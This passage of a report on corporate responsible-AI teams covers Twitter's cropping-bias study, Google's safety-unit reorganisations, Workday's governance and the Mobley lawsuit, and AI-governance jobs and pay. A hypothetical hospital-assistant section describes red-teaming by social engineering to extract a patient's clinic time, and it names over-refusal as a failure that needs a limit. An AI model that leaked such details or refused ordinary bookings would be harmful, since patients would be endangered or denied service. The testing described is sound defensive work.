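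Part of the problem was that the software scored every point in the image and centred the crop on the highest-scoring one. If one face scored 0.51 and the other 0.50, the preview showed the first and cut out the second. A tiny difference in scores therefore determined who was visible, which the researchers called argmax bias.

Twitter's researchers proposed letting users decide how their photographs were cropped, rather than recommending a fairer model. They argued that no measure of parity would be enough, because a person cut out of their own photograph loses something even if the software cuts out every group equally often. In May 2021 Twitter began showing ordinary photographs uncropped on phones, so that the preview matched what the user had chosen to post.

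The study was only one reason Twitter moved away from automatic cropping. Public complaints came first, and in October 2020 two senior executives promised to rely less on it. Twitter was already testing full-size pictures in March 2021. It gave up little by making the change, since full-size photographs may well be more attractive than cropped ones. The study added a measurement and a good argument against merely repairing the model.

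The machine-learning ethics team, which Rumman Chowdhury led from early 2021, then offered outsiders cash prizes for finding further bias in the cropping software. The winner showed that the software favored younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned faces. In October 2021 Twitter published a study by its staff and outside researchers, which found that its ranking of posts amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries studied. The researchers could not explain why. Twitter kept the ranking, which was far more important to its business than the cropping software.

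Musk's layoffs in November 2022 ended Twitter's responsible AI team. The team had published its methods, changed a product that millions of people used and earned Twitter some rare praise, but none of this protected it. No release depended on its approval, so engineers could keep shipping the next day without it.

### Google's reorganisations

The usual threat to a responsible AI team at Google has been a move to another part of the company. Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team studying AI ethics, left in December 2020 after managers objected to a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later, in the first of these moves, the company put its responsible AI research under one executive, Marian Croak, as Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*.

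A separate team called Responsible Innovation reviewed products against Google's published AI principles. It had stopped the release of image generators and voice-imitation software that people could have used for deepfakes, according to Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Most product teams did not have to consult it, whereas every project had to pass a privacy review.

In 2022 Google moved its Responsible Innovation team into the compliance unit of its global affairs division. Google said this would make oversight more central and consistent across products. Some team members feared that the move would influence their judgments.

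Early in 2024 the team lost its leader, and Google split up its roughly 30 members. About 90% moved to trust and safety, and the rest stayed where they were. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details, according to OODA Loop's summary of the article. Nobody seems to have lost their job, but some staff did not know who would do the reviews.

That April Google moved its responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds its most advanced models. Google's *Building for our AI future* says they moved "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility staff had already moved to trust and safety, where Google said it was investing in more testing.

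In August 2026 Google decided to move an AI safety unit of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The Wall Street Journal broke the story after seeing an internal email and staff discussions. The unit's work included testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and studying the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the newspaper's report.

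Staff expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work, and feared that they would then not know which questions to ask. They also worried about their independence, because global affairs handles lobbying and their new superiors would have an interest in how findings sounded to governments. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

Google denied that the move would affect its safety work, saying that many teams worked on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams "closer together" would strengthen their influence on models and products. This is a reasonable argument for ending duplication, but it doesn't address the point about developers, which Google itself made in 2024.

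The move was part of a wider change. Demis Hassabis had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive that summer without a successor, and engineers told Fortune that the laboratory was losing some of its separation from Google (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). The responsibility staff may therefore have been affected by a reorganisation that had other aims. Their fears were also predictions, and testing them would require comparing how many days before release the unit received each model in 2025 and in 2027, and how often developers changed something as a result.

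### Who the team should report to

Companies usually put a responsible AI team under research, engineering, legal or public policy. Each choice gives the team something and takes something away.

| Team reports to | Access | Independence | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Early sight of new models, less contact with finished products | Freedom to choose questions and often to publish | Weak, because products can ship without its work |
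| Engineering | Code, data and the people who can change them | Low, if its manager also answers for release dates | Depends on one or two executives |
| Legal or compliance | Every project that needs a formal review, but less of the code | Some distance from launch targets, with a pull towards the company's own legal risk | Strongest where a law or company rule requires the review |
| Public policy | Senior executives and news of coming laws, but few developers | Exposed to the company's lobbying aims | Depends on how useful the work is to the company's public position |

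Twitter's team was part of engineering, which helped it get the cropping model and the data to test it. Microsoft's ethics and society team was also close to engineering. Both depended for funding on executives who wanted to spend the money on other things. Gebru's departure shows the limit of a research team's freedom, which at Google lasted until a paper dealt with a technology the company considered important.

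Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, on the legal side, has outlasted the others. One likely reason is that company policy names it as the reviewer of sensitive uses, so abolishing it would leave product teams with a step they could not complete. New laws also help, because someone has to work out what they require. But the office's survival does not show that it has had more influence. The closed ethics team may have improved more designs per person, and a legal team can last for years by producing the kind of paperwork that Waldman describes.

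A comparison of three companies can't show which reporting line is best, because the companies differed in too many other ways. Any team the size of Twitter's might have been cut when a new owner laid off half the company. A division's name can also be misleading. In 2024 Google's global affairs division included compliance, trust and safety, and lobbying, so a reviewer there could have had a fairly ordinary compliance job.

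A company can avoid part of the choice by having its product testers sit with the engineers while the person who signs the review answers to a manager elsewhere in the company. Microsoft has roughly this arrangement, and its security advisers worked in a similar way. The arrangement fails if the signer lacks the technical knowledge to question the testers, or if both answer to the same executive two levels up.

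### What a company of 300 people could use

Most of Microsoft's structure would make no sense at the invented company. Microsoft's AI red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, and more than 250 clinicians helped test Microsoft's health assistant. A firm of 300 people doesn't need a council, a panel and a network of champions, and one person may do the work of all three.

A small company could still copy the three criteria for sensitive uses, which fit on half a page. A product manager who wants the software to predict which building sites are dangerous would see that the feature could lead to an injury. But the criteria might well not have flagged the summary assistant, because summarising project files doesn't obviously threaten anyone's health or rights. The salary leak came from an ordinary permissions mistake. A small company therefore needs a few fixed rules for every AI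 feature, as well as a special review for those the criteria flag. The first rule could be Cowork's rule on permissions.

Microsoft's website team has another practice that needs few resources. It runs automated tests on its customer-service agent for safety and for answers that the agent's sources don't support, and halts deployment if the results fall below a set standard. At the invented company, the responsible AI engineer could propose the standard in June, before anyone is in a hurry. A failed test in September would then hold the release without an argument about the engineer's rank. The product manager could still ask to lower the standard, but would have to do so openly.

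When a company rents a model or an application, it can also borrow from the part of Microsoft's new Standard that covers other firms' AI applications. Staff read the supplier's documentation, consider likely misuse, and write down the remaining risk and the reason for going ahead. One page per feature would be enough for this record.

Twitter's method carries over well because it needs only inputs and outputs, not access to the inside of the rented model. The engineer could take 200 site reports that each contain a safety warning and write a second version of each, with the same facts, in the English of someone still learning the language. Suppose the assistant includes the warning from only the fluent version in 27 pairs and from only the other version in 3. If both outcomes were equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in 50,000 tries. The whole test would take about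 a week. The remedy would have to be a change to the instructions, a different model, or a separate list of warnings that the assistant copies word for word.

Google's arguments about access matter less in a small company, where the engineer can walk over to the product team. Independence is harder to get because there are so few managers to report to. The AI governance lead could report to the company's lawyer, its finance chief, or, if someone else sets the release dates, its chief technology officer. The product executive who wants the October launch should not also decide the governance lead's pay.

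The company should also include the review in its release checklist and assign it to a job title, with a named deputy. A small firm's whole responsible AI team can disappear when one person resigns. If the checklist still requires a signature after that, somebody has to find a replacement or explain to the founder why the review is no longer necessary.

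## Workday: responsible AI at a business software vendor

Workday is far larger than the invented company of 300 people but in much the same business. More than 11,500 organisations use its software for managing staff and finances, according to court filings described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Its responsible AI staff answer to executives, but customers' lawyers and purchasing departments question them too. Since 2023 the company has been fighting a lawsuit over whether its hiring tools discriminate.

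### The officer and the team

Kelly Trindel, Workday's chief responsible AI officer, used to work for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces American laws against job discrimination. In 2016 she testified to the commission about AI. She organised and led its internal task force on AI, according to The AI Summit New York's *Kelly Trindel*. She left for the private sector in 2018 and worked in Workday's public policy team before setting up the company's responsible AI programme.

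Her staff include social scientists, data scientists and engineers, according to Workday's *What Is Responsible AI?*. Workday's advertisement for a related post, *Senior Program Manager Data Privacy Engineering AI*, required at least six years in technology risk, corporate governance, product development or compliance, and a degree or certificate in a quantitative or engineering subject. It asked only for familiarity with responsible AI or a "strong interest" in it. Workday apparently thought a risk manager could learn about fairness more easily than an ethicist could learn how a company works.

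In 2023 Trindel reported to the chief compliance officer, which made her team's work independent of the product teams, according to UNLEASH (2023). She also told the legal scholar Kevin Werbach in a podcast interview that the team sits in the legal department. Workday's *Trust by Design* says that a Responsible AI Advisory Board, which she manages, reviews the programme and new capabilities. To make up for the distance from engineering, Trindel built a network of "champions" on all the product teams, who look at ideas and prototypes early (TechRadar, *Things are getting a little bit scary*). This structure is close to Microsoft's and has the same weakness, since the champions' own managers also want the product to ship.

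### What a high-risk feature has to pass

Workday sets a sensitivity level for each new AI application. Trindel told Werbach that the level depends on the context and the possible effect on people, and that hiring and performance evaluation are especially sensitive. The same technique can therefore get a higher level when it matches applicants to vacancies than when it matches invoices to purchase orders, because a mistake can keep someone from getting a job rather than delay a payment.

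Staff from several departments assess the risks of a sensitive feature, and the company also has model review boards. In *The Rise of the C-Suite Role AI-First Companies Can't Ignore*, Trindel describes some of the practical requirements. For example, a person may have to check an important decision, and designers have to settle how the software explains a recommendation and how users can contest the result. AI agents should have access only to the data they need for the task, much like Microsoft's Copilot Cowork.

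Nearly all of this comes from Workday itself, though two outside firms have examined parts of the programme. According to Workday's *Responsible AI Practices*, Schellman certified the programme under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and Coalfire compared it with a voluntary framework from the US government's standards institute. These checks are evidence that the company has a process and follows it, but not that a particular tool treats older applicants fairly.

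On the scale of authority, the programme looks like mandatory review with a route to senior executives. It is less clear whether a review board can hold back a feature that a product executive wants to ship. Trindel writes that officers like her "aren't there to be naysayers or to slow things down", and her article gives no example of a feature she stopped.

Her case for the job is largely commercial. She writes that companies with mature AI programmes see average revenue growth of 18 per cent, and that spotting risks early can protect up to 24 per cent of a company's market value. The growth figure proves little, since a fast-growing company can more easily afford a mature AI programme. Her better argument is that checking a design early costs less than rebuilding a product that customers already use.

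### Certificates and questionnaires

Large organisations have long sent software vendors a security questionnaire before signing a contract, and many now add questions about AI. They might ask which company supplies the model, whether their data is used for training, whether anyone has tested the model for bias and whether an administrator can switch it off. A certificate lets the vendor answer some of these questions once instead of separately for each customer.

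Workday clearly had customers in mind when it built its programme. In *Responsible AI Governance at Workday*, Sauer, writing as the company's chief legal officer, says it wants to align its AI principles with the expectations of customers and others. Workday (2025) said it had sought the two outside evaluations voluntarily to give customers confidence. The duties in the job advertisement include representing Workday's "responsible innovation to customers". Trindel has also presented a webinar about AI governance at Dow, a chemical company and Workday customer.

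Part of the responsible AI team's job is selling. This can help the team inside the company, because an answer to a customer is a promise that someone may later check. If the team has told a hospital that every recommendation comes with an explanation, a product manager who wants to drop the explanation has to argue with the sales department as well.

### New York's audits and Europe's postponed duties

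New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated tool that substantially helps decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. Fines reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

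These duties fall on the employer, but an employer that rents a tool rarely knows enough about it to commission the audit without the vendor's help. Because the law gives customers a reason to ask for a bias test, the vendor's responsible AI staff have reason to prepare one in advance.

The law is easy to avoid, though. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule a human conclusion. An employer can therefore avoid them by saying that its recruiters only glance at the score. Enforcement has also been weak. City officials checked 32 companies and found one apparent breach. State auditors reviewed the same companies and reported in December 2025 that they had found at least 17.

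The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on vendors. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The vendor must manage the tool's risks throughout its life, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the tool to keep logs and allow human oversight. Before selling the tool, the vendor must also assess whether it meets these requirements. These duties were to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027. A responsible AI lead who had been using the earlier deadline to argue for staff or test data now has a weaker case.

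Some American states are putting more pressure on employers. Mills reports that since October 2026, Connecticut has barred them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. This gives employers more reason to question the companies that sell them AI software.

### Calculating an impact ratio

An audit under Local Law 144 compares how often a tool favours different groups. Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B apply for jobs, and the tool advances 50 from group A and 30 from group B. The selection rates are 50 per cent and 30 per cent. The impact ratio divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate:

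30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

Group B's applicants advanced at 0.6 times the rate of group A's. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although a lawyer may use the published figure in a discrimination case.

Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For those tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, and divides those shares in the same way.

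The ratio doesn't show how easily chance could produce the gap. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 250 tries. If the tool had advanced 5 of 10 people in one group and 3 of 10 in the other, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

Nor does it show the cause. In the following breakdown, the same 200 people applied for two kinds of job.

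| Job | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 48 of 80 advanced (60%) | 24 of 40 advanced (60%) |
| Data analysis | 2 of 20 advanced (10%) | 6 of 60 advanced (10%) |
| Both | 50 of 100 advanced (50%) | 30 of 100 advanced (30%) |

The tool advanced both groups at the same rate within each job. The overall gap arose because more of group B applied for the job that was harder to get. The opposite can also happen, where the overall figure looks fine even though the tool works badly for one employer or vacancy. This is a particular concern for a vendor that pools applicants from thousands of customers.

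A good ratio does not show that a tool is good, either, since one that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1. An employer whose tool has a poor ratio may still be within the law if it can show that the requirement behind the gap is necessary for the job. It might be able to show this for a forklift licence, but a preference for recent graduates would be much harder to defend.

The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could do well on all three and still mark down older applicants, for example because they graduated in 1995.

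### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had a CV that showed he graduated in 1995. He sued Workday in February 2023, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and every employer had turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

American discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him try again, and in February he added the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*.

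In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that theory plausible in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. The relevant laws define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Lin reasoned that if an employer hands over a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whoever takes it on can be liable, whether a person or a program does the work.

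Lin tested Workday's position by imagining a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using it would not know, so they would not have discriminated on purpose. If the law did not apply to the vendor, nobody would be liable for deliberate discrimination.

The court had to assume at that stage that Mobley's allegations were true, so Lin did not decide whether Workday was in fact an agent. She dismissed the claim that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, regardless of intent.

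The case became much bigger in May 2025, when Lin provisionally allowed a nationwide collective action over age discrimination. People aged 40 or over could join if they had applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 and the software had denied them a recommendation. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match. It extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and shows the employer a rating of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

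Workday argued that it did not recommend anyone, and Lin replied that rating applicants in this way looked very much like recommending them. But the standard at this stage was low, and the only immediate effect was that applicants would receive notice of the case. More than 15,000 applicants have since joined it.

In July 2025 Lin ruled that the collective also covered features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before, according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*. A responsible AI team can review such features after a purchase, but it can't influence how they were originally designed.

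In January 2026 the judge said that evidence indicated the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

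In September the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a class action. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports their claim that people sent more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

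Workday argues in its November filings that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the case, and that employers decide whether to switch the features on and whom to reject. Bot Mutiny also reports that, according to the filings, the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the idea that a rejection is evidence that the software played a part. It can't show that the software made no difference, because people join such a case after employers turn them down. A proper comparison would need the rejection rates of all applicants, by age, with the feature on and off.

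Mobley v. Workday could give responsible AI staff a stronger argument than security chiefs got from the cases against Joe Sullivan and Timothy Brown, which concerned disclosure. If Mobley wins, Workday will be liable for what its product did to applicants. An engineer who wants to remove graduation dates from a scoring model could then point to a legal cost that the company couldn't avoid by wording its website carefully.

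Applicants can still bring private lawsuits, and these also matter more than they did in 2024, when the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and that in September the EEOC ordered its staff to close such investigations.

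### Bias tests that only lawyers could use

The lawsuit has also given Workday a reason to keep its bias tests secret. The plaintiffs asked for the tests of Candidate Skills Match, and in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected them. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests' overall purpose was legal advice rather than business use, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. Only people who needed the tests for legal advice could see the data, code and results, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*. Lin upheld the ruling in June.

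Privileged tests may still improve a product if the lawyers tell engineers what to fix. But the engineers learn less about the fault than they would from the full results. A company that routinely uses the results for product decisions may also find it harder to keep them privileged. Trindel told Werbach that bias testing is part of Workday's AI governance, while the company told the court that these particular tests had a legal purpose. Both statements can be true if Workday runs more than one kind of test.

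Workday's public "AI Fact Sheet" mentions that the company tests for bias, and Beeler ruled that this did not waive privilege. An applicant who doubts the tool therefore cannot see the test results, even though customers can learn that a test took place. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, recommends that other companies also keep their bias tests privileged and run separate tests for regulators. A team in the legal department is well placed to manage this.

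The court would not make Workday give the plaintiffs the applicants' records because Workday's contracts say that customers own them, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). A vendor's responsible AI staff can also have trouble getting hiring data. To calculate an impact ratio from real hiring, they need to know who advanced and which group each person belonged to. The customer may know only who advanced, and may be unwilling to share that.

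### What customers do not ask about

Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, set up an Office of Ethical and Humane Use in 2018, after employees protested against its contract with the US border agency. Salesforce kept the contract, but in 2019 it barred customers from using its software to sell semi-automatic weapons and some other firearms to private buyers. Retailers are unlikely to have asked for this rule in a questionnaire, since it restricted what they could sell, so the pressure for it must have come from elsewhere.

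Customer demand probably gives staff more influence than a page of principles does, at least over harms that customers would suffer. The responsible AI engineer at the invented company can usually only advise, but could insist on a test if a hospital asked about file permissions before signing a $200,000 contract. However, the sales team might answer the hospital's question without telling the engineer.

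Job applicants are in a weaker position because they don't buy the software. An employer wants good candidates, less work for its recruiters and no lawsuits. It will ask the vendor about bias mainly when it could be liable, and then it will tend to ask about the groups named in the law. A vendor that tested only what New York employers must publish would have impact ratios for race and sex but not for age, which is the subject of the collective action.

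Answering questionnaires also takes time. Twenty-five a month at three hours each would take 75 hours, nearly half of one person's working month. Teams can reuse their answers, and a certificate saves some work, but small teams may still spend more time describing their tests than designing new ones. A manager could check for this by recording how many of the year's tests began with a customer's question and how many with a complaint, an incident or a hunch.

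Workday's public record isn't enough to determine how much its customers have changed its products. It documents certificates, a fact sheet and an officer who meets customers, all of which are visible to customers before they sign a contract. Better evidence would be a feature that Workday redesigned because a buyer objected to it, or one that it redesigned for applicants' benefit without a buyer asking.

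## AI governance as an occupation: skills, certificates and hiring

Workday's advertisement for a programme manager put experience in areas such as risk and compliance ahead of knowledge of responsible AI. A few years earlier, employers in this field were more likely to want researchers. The table shows how Rismani and Moon classified advertisements from 2020 to 2022.

| Occupation | Adverts | Main task | What employers asked for |
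|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | Solve problems of fairness, safety or privacy for the company | Usually a PhD in computer science, programming, clear writing |
| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | Assess a system's effects on people and advise on policy | Often a PhD, research methods, some data analysis |
| Data scientist | 10 | Test models for fairness and transparency | Programming, statistics, knowledge of audits and AI rules |
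| Engineer | 8 | Build tools that check for bias and safety faults | Software development, machine learning, system safety |
| Manager | 7 | Bring responsible AI into a product, or start a company programme | Business sense, experience of shipping products |
| Director | 4 | Set the strategy for the whole company | Influence with senior people, technical and policy knowledge |
| Policy analyst | 4 | Interpret laws and apply them inside the company | Knowledge of law and precedent, sound judgment |

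The few remaining advertisements had titles such as data ethicist. Only one, for a "safety specialist", was mainly about finding failures in products built on language models, which is now a common task.

The people who held these jobs often didn't match the advertisements. Employers preferred managers with technical degrees, but most of the managers Rismani and Moon interviewed had studied subjects such as philosophy, media or policy, and had taught themselves about AI ethics. Many interviewees had created their own jobs. Advertisements asked for expertise in many disciplines, while the people doing the work usually knew one or two well and could talk to specialists in the others.

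### Skills of a responsible AI engineer

Rismani and Moon interviewed no engineers, so their account of the engineer's job comes from eight job advertisements. Few of those employers asked for good communication skills, but the job probably involves more communication than the advertisements suggest.

Suppose a company that makes a hospital booking system adds an assistant that answers patients' messages. Under company policy, the assistant must not give medical advice. An engineer can't test that rule as written. "Which clinic treats knees?" is a booking question, "Can I stop my tablets before the blood test?" is a medical one, and "I've had chest pain since this morning" should get a reply with an emergency number at once.

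The engineer reviews such cases with a nurse and a lawyer, then turns the policy into three requirements. The assistant must pass every medication question to a nurse, show the emergency number first when a message describes an emergency, and refuse no more than 2 per cent of ordinary booking requests. Without the limit on refusals, the company could satisfy its policy with an assistant that refused almost every request.

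To build the evaluation, the engineer collects several hundred messages, including misspelt ones and some in the other languages patients use. Two nurses label each message separately. If they disagree, the policy is probably unclear, and the engineer takes the case back to the policy's author. A second language model can grade the assistant's answers, but the engineer first has to compare its grades with a nurse's on a sample of answers.

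The engineer also needs enough statistics to work out how high the failure rate could be after a perfect test score. If the assistant handles all 100 medication questions correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. A rule of thumb for this limit, when no test fails, is to divide 3 by the number of tests. At 2,000 medication questions a month, a 3 per cent failure rate would be 60 wrong answers. To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, the engineer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

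An engineer testing for misuse starts with what a particular person might want. A violent former partner, for example, may want to know when a patient will be at the clinic. The engineer might pose as the patient's husband, ask the assistant to "confirm" a time, or spread the request over several messages. The company saves every attack that works as a test and reruns it whenever the model or its instructions change.

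After the release, the engineer monitors figures such as the share of messages the assistant refuses. A jump from 2 to 9 per cent overnight may mean the supplier has changed the model. Some failures don't show up in any figure, so someone also reads a random sample of conversations, with patients' names removed. The engineer and the product manager agree in advance what would make them switch the assistant off, and who can do it at night.

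More recent descriptions of AI governance staff put less emphasis on building things. techUK says these staff are often most valuable for bringing together experts from law, engineering and risk, and that nobody should expect them to know every field deeply. This description fits a governance lead better than an engineer. The two jobs overlap most when someone has to turn a policy into a requirement, which takes both legal and technical knowledge.

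### How many companies do this work, and who leads it

Official statistics are little help in counting these jobs. Rismani and Moon searched the US government's catalogue of 923 occupations and found no matching title. Most figures come from surveys, often by organisations with a commercial interest in the subject.

IAPP and Credo AI's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) is one of the most detailed surveys of the occupation. The IAPP, the privacy profession's association, sells a certificate in AI governance, and Credo AI sells software for it. Although the report is dated 2025, the IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries for it in spring 2024.

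In the survey, 77 per cent of organisations were working on AI governance. The published breakdown by headcount implies that a little under half of those with fewer than 100 employees were doing so, compared with nearly two thirds of those with 100 to 999 and more than nine in ten of those with over 25,000. The invented company of 300 people would therefore not be unusual whether or not it had a programme.

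"Working on" AI governance could mean doing very little. Only 39 per cent of organisations had an AI governance committee, and 64 per cent of respondents thought the budget was too small. Companies in the report's case studies often had a written policy for some time before they gave anyone the job full time.

Most AI governance teams were small. Only 10 of 671 respondents said their organisation would need no more AI governance staff in the next year, but only 8 per cent said it was recruiting an AI governance professional. Many companies apparently meant to give the work to existing employees. The average forecast of 9.8 people needed per organisation is therefore a poor guide to vacancies, and a few very large companies also raised that average.

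Committees may have become more common since then. In Cisco's *2026 Data and Privacy Benchmark Study* (2026), only 23 per cent of organisations lacked a dedicated AI governance committee, although Cisco surveyed a different group, technology and security staff with privacy duties. Only 12 per cent described their committees as mature and proactive.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), also covers who leads the work. It uses a survey of business leaders that the index's staff ran with the consulting firm McKinsey in 2024 and 2025, with no respondents from China.

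| Who has primary responsibility | IAPP and Credo AI, 2024 | Stanford HAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | Counted under security |
| Security | 5% | 21% |
| Legal, risk and compliance | 22% (legal and compliance) | 19% (risk and compliance), 6% (legal) |
| IT or engineering | 17% (IT) | 8% (engineering) |
| Data | 10% | 13% |
| Dedicated AI governance roles | Very few separate departments | 17% |

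The surveys' categories differ too much for an exact comparison, but in both, most companies had given AI governance to an existing department. IAPP (2023) had reported in December 2023 that 60 per cent of organisations either had a dedicated AI governance function or would probably set one up within a year. A "function" may be one lawyer with a new duty, so that figure doesn't necessarily contradict the later ones, but it is a poor forecast of new departments.

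AI governance work is often assigned to a department by chance. In 2018, the legal and data protection department at Randstad, a recruitment company, was the first to notice the legal problems AI could cause, and it still runs the programme. IBM gave the work to its privacy office, which it later renamed the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology.

IAPP and Credo AI argue that privacy, ethics and compliance departments are probably the best choice to lead AI governance. Where privacy led, 67 per cent of respondents were confident that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act, compared with 36 per cent where IT led. These figures measure confidence rather than actual compliance, and the gap may have little to do with which department leads. Organisations where IT led were also less likely to use AI, and respondents at organisations without AI were much less confident in general.

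### The 17 per cent growth figure

Stanford HAI lists "AI-specific governance roles grew 17% in 2025" among the chapter's highlights. This sounds like growth in the number of jobs, and the IAPP presented it that way in *A view from DC*, citing it as evidence that the profession was maturing rapidly.

The figure seems to be a mistake. The chapter's discussion of governance has no count of jobs. It reports that the share of organisations giving AI-specific roles primary responsibility for AI governance rose from 14 to 17 per cent, an increase of about a fifth. Because this is the share of organisations that gave a particular answer, a company that hired fifty specialists would count the same as one that changed a single employee's title.

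Over the same year, the share of organisations that put risk and compliance departments in charge rose by twice as many percentage points, from 13 to 19 per cent, and the share with nobody in charge fell from 9 to 5 per cent. The survey is therefore better evidence that companies are assigning the work to someone than that they are creating a new occupation for it.

### Pay

The best pay figures also come from the IAPP, whose *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025) is based on a March and April 2025 survey of more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries. Median pay was $123,000 for people who worked only on privacy, $151,800 for those who worked only on AI governance, and $169,700 for those who did both. In the technology sector, the median was $205,000 for legal and compliance staff and $221,000 for people in technical AI governance jobs.

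People who do both kinds of work may earn more because they are more senior, or because more of them live in the United States. At least 77 per cent of respondents held one of the association's certificates, so the survey provides little information about people who entered the field by another route. A self-taught engineer at a small software company could earn much less.

The IAPP also found that respondents with its certificates generally had higher median pay, and that those with several earned more still. It concedes that this doesn't prove certificates raise pay. Seniority could explain the difference. For example, senior staff might earn $180,000 and junior staff $100,000, whether or not they have a certificate. If 70% of certificate holders were senior, but only 40% of other staff were, certificate holders would earn $156,000 on average and other staff $132,000, a difference of $24,000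 that the certificate did not cause.

### A certificate for a person and a certificate for a company

The association's certificate is called Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, or AIGP. Candidates take an exam of 100 multiple-choice questions on four subjects: the basics of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, how to govern the development of an AI system, and how to govern its use. They need no work experience, whereas the security profession's CISSP normally requires five years. techUK lists the AIGP training course at 13 hours.

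An exam of this kind can test whether a candidate knows when a company must carry out an impact assessment, but not whether they would notice that an AI assistant searches with the wrong permissions, or could persuade a product manager to delay a launch. It may still be useful to a lawyer who needs to learn the vocabulary of AI, or an engineer who has never read a regulation.

The association sells the AIGP exam, so it benefits when employers value the certificate. Its report with Credo AI includes an endorsement from an executive at the IT company HCLTech, who holds the AIGP and says it helps candidates stand out. Such surveys can still be accurate, but employers and applicants should look for independent evidence. techUK warns that organisations have little guidance on which qualifications show real expertise, and lists competing courses that take from 6 to 30 hours.

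Workday is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, duties and routines a company uses to control its use of AI. The company has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certification body then examines records and interviews staff. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers.

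This certificate therefore doesn't show that any product is safe or that any employee is competent. An auditor visiting the maker of the summary assistant would ask whether the company had assessed the assistant's risks, who had accepted them, and whether staff had followed the procedure. The auditor would not normally log in as a contractor and look for salaries. Training firms also sell courses on the standard, but their certificates show only that someone has learned how to apply or audit it.

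The standard can still help staff. In Stanford HAI's survey, 36 per cent of respondents said the standard influenced their responsible AI work. A company must continue internal audits to keep its certificate, so a governance lead can argue for keeping the people who do them.

### What the EU AI Act requires of staff

The EU's AI Act imposes two duties that directly affect staffing. The first concerns AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. Article 4 originally required companies that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had enough of it.

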